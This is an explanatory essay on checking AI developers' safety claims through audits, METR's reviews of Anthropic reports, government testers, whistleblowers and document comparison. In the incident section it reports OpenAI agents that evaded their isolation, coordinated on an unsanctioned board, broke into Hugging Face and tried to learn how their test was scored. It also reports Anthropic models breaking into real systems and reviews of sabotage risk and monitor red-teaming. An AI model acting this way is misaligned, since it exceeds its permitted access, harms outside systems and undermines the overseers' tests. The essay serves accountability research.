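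These rulings also affect how legislators should draft a duty to itemise changes. The old wording, the new wording and the date are plain facts about a company's own document, so a requirement to publish them would be comparatively easy to defend. Requiring the company to label its own change "weaker" would be riskier, because the company may sincerely disagree. A cautious law would require both texts and the type of change, but would drop the direction of the change from Zhu's list, along with the rule that weakened promises come first. Readers could usually work out the direction by comparing the two texts.

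### Enforcement so far

By the end of 2026, these laws had hardly been enforced. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, appears to have brought no public case in the law's first year. New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their laws, and the European Commission, which had been able to issue fines for only a few months, had issued none that are publicly known.

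A federal challenge could also interrupt state enforcement. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says it is unclear whether the government will use the order against California, New York or Illinois.

Even with active enforcement, the size of the penalties would matter. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion risks at most $1 million for one violation in California, or 0.01% of that revenue, but up to $300 million in Europe. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected Californian penalty is at most $100,000, which is less than a single large customer contract may be worth. The state could argue that each false assurance to each customer is a separate violation, so the same lie to 500 hospitals could cost up to $500 million. SB 53 doesn't define how to count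 violations, and the first court ruling on this may affect deterrence more than the $1 million limit does.

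## Auditors, government testers and employees as checks

A developer that misleads a hospital faces a penalty only if somebody finds out. Comparing hashes of the documents it gave the hospital and the regulator is little help, because the two are supposed to differ in length and detail. Somebody has to read both to judge whether they agree in meaning, whether the developer left out results and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence.

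An outside reviewer with access to internal evidence can find errors in a developer's published claims, as happened with a survey at Anthropic. In its Risk Report of February 2026, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of its entry-level researchers. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, obtained the survey questions and a summary of Anthropic's follow-up conversations. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five employees had not at first chosen the answer "unlikely", and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question. The published sentence was therefore inaccurate, although "fifteen of sixteen" would have supported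 much the same argument.

METR had a more serious objection to the survey itself. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% would have given the same answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

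### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a process in which an independent party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. This access can include the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The access an auditor needs depends on how much doubt the audit is meant to remove, which the proposal grades in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

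| Level | What auditors examine | What readers must still take on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company told the auditor | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That no well-planned deception succeeded | Not yet feasible |
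| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough direct checks to rule out material deception | That the standards themselves are good enough | Not yet feasible |

So a developer that tried to deceive its auditor might succeed at the two levels feasible today. An audit is still likely to catch honest errors and careless wording, as in the survey.

Audits also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. If the invented report's model was audited with its output filter on, the audit should lapse on the day the provider switches the filter off. Some of the proposal's 48 contributors work for METR or other organisations that assess AI developers, and would gain from more demand for audits.

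### What METR saw behind the redactions

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. It saw drafts with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, gives more detail. For this review, METR asked what kind of information each redaction covered, whether Anthropic's stated reason for it was right, whether it struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

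Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of them would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it said part of one could be published with little harm. It considered the stated reasons for the first four appropriate and suggested adding operational security to the reason for the fifth.

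But METR checked only the gaps that Anthropic had marked. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that was not in the report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included it. For example, Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also disclosed flaws in its test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested, so leaving out the flaws made it look more dangerous, but it also left readers of the public report with a score that Anthropic no longer fully trusted.

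The review led Anthropic to revise its report. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, and published reviews of both the original and the revised draft. But Anthropic had not yet published the revision, and METR (2026) expected the public text to resemble the draft "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording". METR could have published a salted hash of the draft, so that Anthropic could later show exactly which text METR had approved.

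In November 2026 METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after receiving internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewing employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a companion review of the August 2026 Risk Report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

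Outsiders can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right decision. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, but without METR they would have had to trust Anthropic's. That is an improvement, particularly because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors while alarming regulators.

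### Who set the terms

METR's terms have varied from one review to the next. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May 2026, describes a pilot with four companies. Participants could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a lighter review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal report.

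| Review | What METR saw | What companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redact or veto | Had one point reworded |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal review | Redact or veto | Redacted nothing |
| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | Non-public information from each company | Redact, often without notice, or withdraw silently | Removed some supporting details |
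| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal risk report | Redact or veto | Redacted nothing |
| Speed of research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data, staff interviews | Redact, with notice | Redacted most of the key evidence |

When a company can veto publication of an outside review, readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell whether it blocked a worse one, even if it has never used the veto. Withdrawing a review without disclosing it creates the same problem as running twenty tests and publishing one. METR has said it wants to stop giving companies general vetoes and let them control only redactions.

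Anthropic largely chose the scope of METR's reviews by inviting METR and writing the reports under review, though METR picked which claims to assess. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared.

Money is less of a problem. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Donations fund it, and its *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next.

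### Investigations after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR published a *Brief independent investigation*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test scored them, not to steal its answers.

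A second investigator is most useful on questions like what the agents were trying to do. Two teams with the same logs should count the same number of messages, but they may reasonably disagree about the agents' aims, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer. METR took no fee, but it still depended on OpenAI for records of the agents' reasoning, and it lists the investigation among its partnerships with companies.

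Preparing files for an outside investigation can lead a company to discover omissions in its own disclosures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it noticed a set the search had missed that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The omission appears to have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic might not have found it if it hadn't had to assemble the files for METR.

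### Government testers

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they have found safety problems that developers then fixed. They can also publish their own accounts. The UK institute reported an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that its assessment of the four cases left this incident out and promised a separate analysis, which readers will be able to compare with the institute's account.

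A government tester doesn't depend on developers' fees, and other regulators take its reports seriously. But it tests the version that the developer provides. Without a proof or a hardware signature that ties the test to a specific snapshot of the model, it can't be sure that customers will get the same version. It may also have diplomatic or security reasons to withhold findings.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

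Does it matter who chooses and pays an auditor? The best evidence comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, and plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules with several parts:

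- Plants received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers revisited some plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a *back-check*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

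Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the new rules almost certainly caused the difference. The experiment can't show which part of the package had the largest effect, since the treated plants got all of it. It also involved a quantity that a second engineer can measure with the same instrument. To back-check an AI audit, a second team would have to repeat some of the first team's tests on the same snapshot, and the two teams might still disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

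The lesson applies more to the commercial auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 than to METR, which takes no fees. Developers will hire those auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did. A state agency could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends starting with weaker safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

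### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has since published an update on the arrangement describing the access it intends to give. But the METR reviews of October and November were done under earlier agreements. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they did not have the access described in the update and expected different terms in future. McCandlish called the November study separate from the embedded evaluators. It is therefore too early to judge the pledge by its results.

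Short stays inside companies suggest that embedding outside evaluators can work. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In October METR published results from a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. But an evaluator who sits with the engineers may never see what the sales team told a hospital, so the pledge needs to cover contracts and filings as well as models if it is to help keep disclosures consistent.

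The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and as of early November no signatory appears to have announced an auditor. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

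### What employees can reveal

An auditor can ask only about things it knows or suspects, but an employee may know that the developer ran an attack test twenty times, or that a manager asked for a paragraph to be marked confidential because it was embarrassing. Employees are often the only people who can reveal a document that the company never gave its auditor.

In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned and criticised the company in public. He was unusually well placed to judge whether those reports matched the evidence. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argues that AI companies are not careful enough and need a different culture. He does not accuse OpenAI of publishing a false result or point to an error in the reports, but his resignation is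 a reason to examine them more closely.

Most employees know much less than Robinson did. An engineer who sees 12 successful attacks in the internal report and 2 in the hospital's copy may suspect fraud, not knowing that the second figure comes from a later model. A salesperson might know what the hospital heard but not what the testers found. An employee's report is usually less useful as proof than as a lead for someone who can obtain all the documents.

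Speaking up is also risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that Robinson resigned. Mowshowitz writes that the company felt forced to fire them. The timing alone doesn't show retaliation, but the firings may make colleagues more cautious whatever the reason. Anonymity offers limited protection when few people know the reported fact. If only four engineers knew about the twenty test runs, the company could narrow the source of an anonymous report to those four.

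Contracts can stop employees from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that OpenAI's departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the terms soon afterwards. An employee who wants to report a misleading safety document therefore has reason to check the confidentiality clause, any ban on criticism and the conditions attached to shares. The law sets some limits on such terms. For instance, companies may not use contracts to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

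California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on more general employment law. A developer could close this gap by promising to protect anyone who reports a conflict between two safety documents. Chan suggests in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers state whether employees can report serious departures from a *model spec*, a document that describes how a model should behave.

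### Comparing every version claim by claim

None of METR's published reviews was designed to compare everything a developer had told its different audiences about one model. An auditor could make that comparison in five steps.

1. *Collect the documents from both ends.* The developer supplies every safety report, filing and written assurance about a particular snapshot, with a hash of each. The auditor then asks regulators and a random sample of customers for the copies they received. A regulator that can't release its copy can still confirm the hash.
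2. *Split the documents into claims.* For each claim, the auditor records the snapshot, the safeguards in use, the measure, the result and any conditions. Two people do this separately.
3. *Match the claims.* The auditor decides whether each pair agrees, conflicts or describes different systems, and whether the reader of a shorter version would know that something was missing.
4. *Trace a sample back to the raw results.* Here the auditor also looks for tests that appear in the developer's records but in none of its documents.
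5. *Publish a signed list of differences.* The developer may correct factual errors and ask the auditor to withhold dangerous or secret details, but it can't remove an entry.

For the invented report, the list might contain these entries.

| Subject | Full report | Hospital's account | Published entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 12 of 400 | 2 of 400 | Conflict |
| Most effective technique | 12 of 40 attempts succeeded | Paragraph withheld, with a note | Disclosed omission that changes the meaning of the overall rate |
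| Output filter | On during the tests | Off in the hospital's service | Different system |

The second entry shows the hospital that the overall success rate is misleading without revealing how the attack works. Chan proposes something similar for model specs. For every behaviour in the spec, the developer would either report a test result or explain why there is none, which would make omissions easy to see.

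Sampling customers, like keeping a public log, is more likely to expose a widespread lie than a rare one. Suppose a developer has 500 customers and the auditor collects copies of the safety disclosures sent to 50 of them. If 50 of the 500 customers received a false figure, the auditor will almost certainly find at least one of them. If only five received it, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%. The auditor should therefore oversample large customers and hospitals, where a false figure could do the most harm, and let any customer submit a document for comparison.

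Deciding whether two passages match requires judgement, as Zhu's coding of policy changes did. Two careful auditors could disagree about whether "attacks rarely succeeded" fairly summarises a 3% success rate. The auditor should publish the two passages side by side where secrecy allows, and record any objection from the developer.

Developers may also respond by saying less. Chan warns that pressure to show adherence could lead them to write vaguer specs. A developer that expects its documents to be compared could similarly write "attacks rarely succeeded" in all of them without giving a number. The auditor could discourage this by reporting how many claims were too vague to check.

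The procedure can't catch a conflict with something nobody wrote down, such as a reassurance given by phone. It also can't catch a false figure that appears in every version, unless the auditor happens to trace it to the raw results. Because one organisation would hold all of a developer's confidential accounts, the procedure also creates a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor could reduce the risk by reading the most dangerous passages on the developer's premises and keeping only their hashes.
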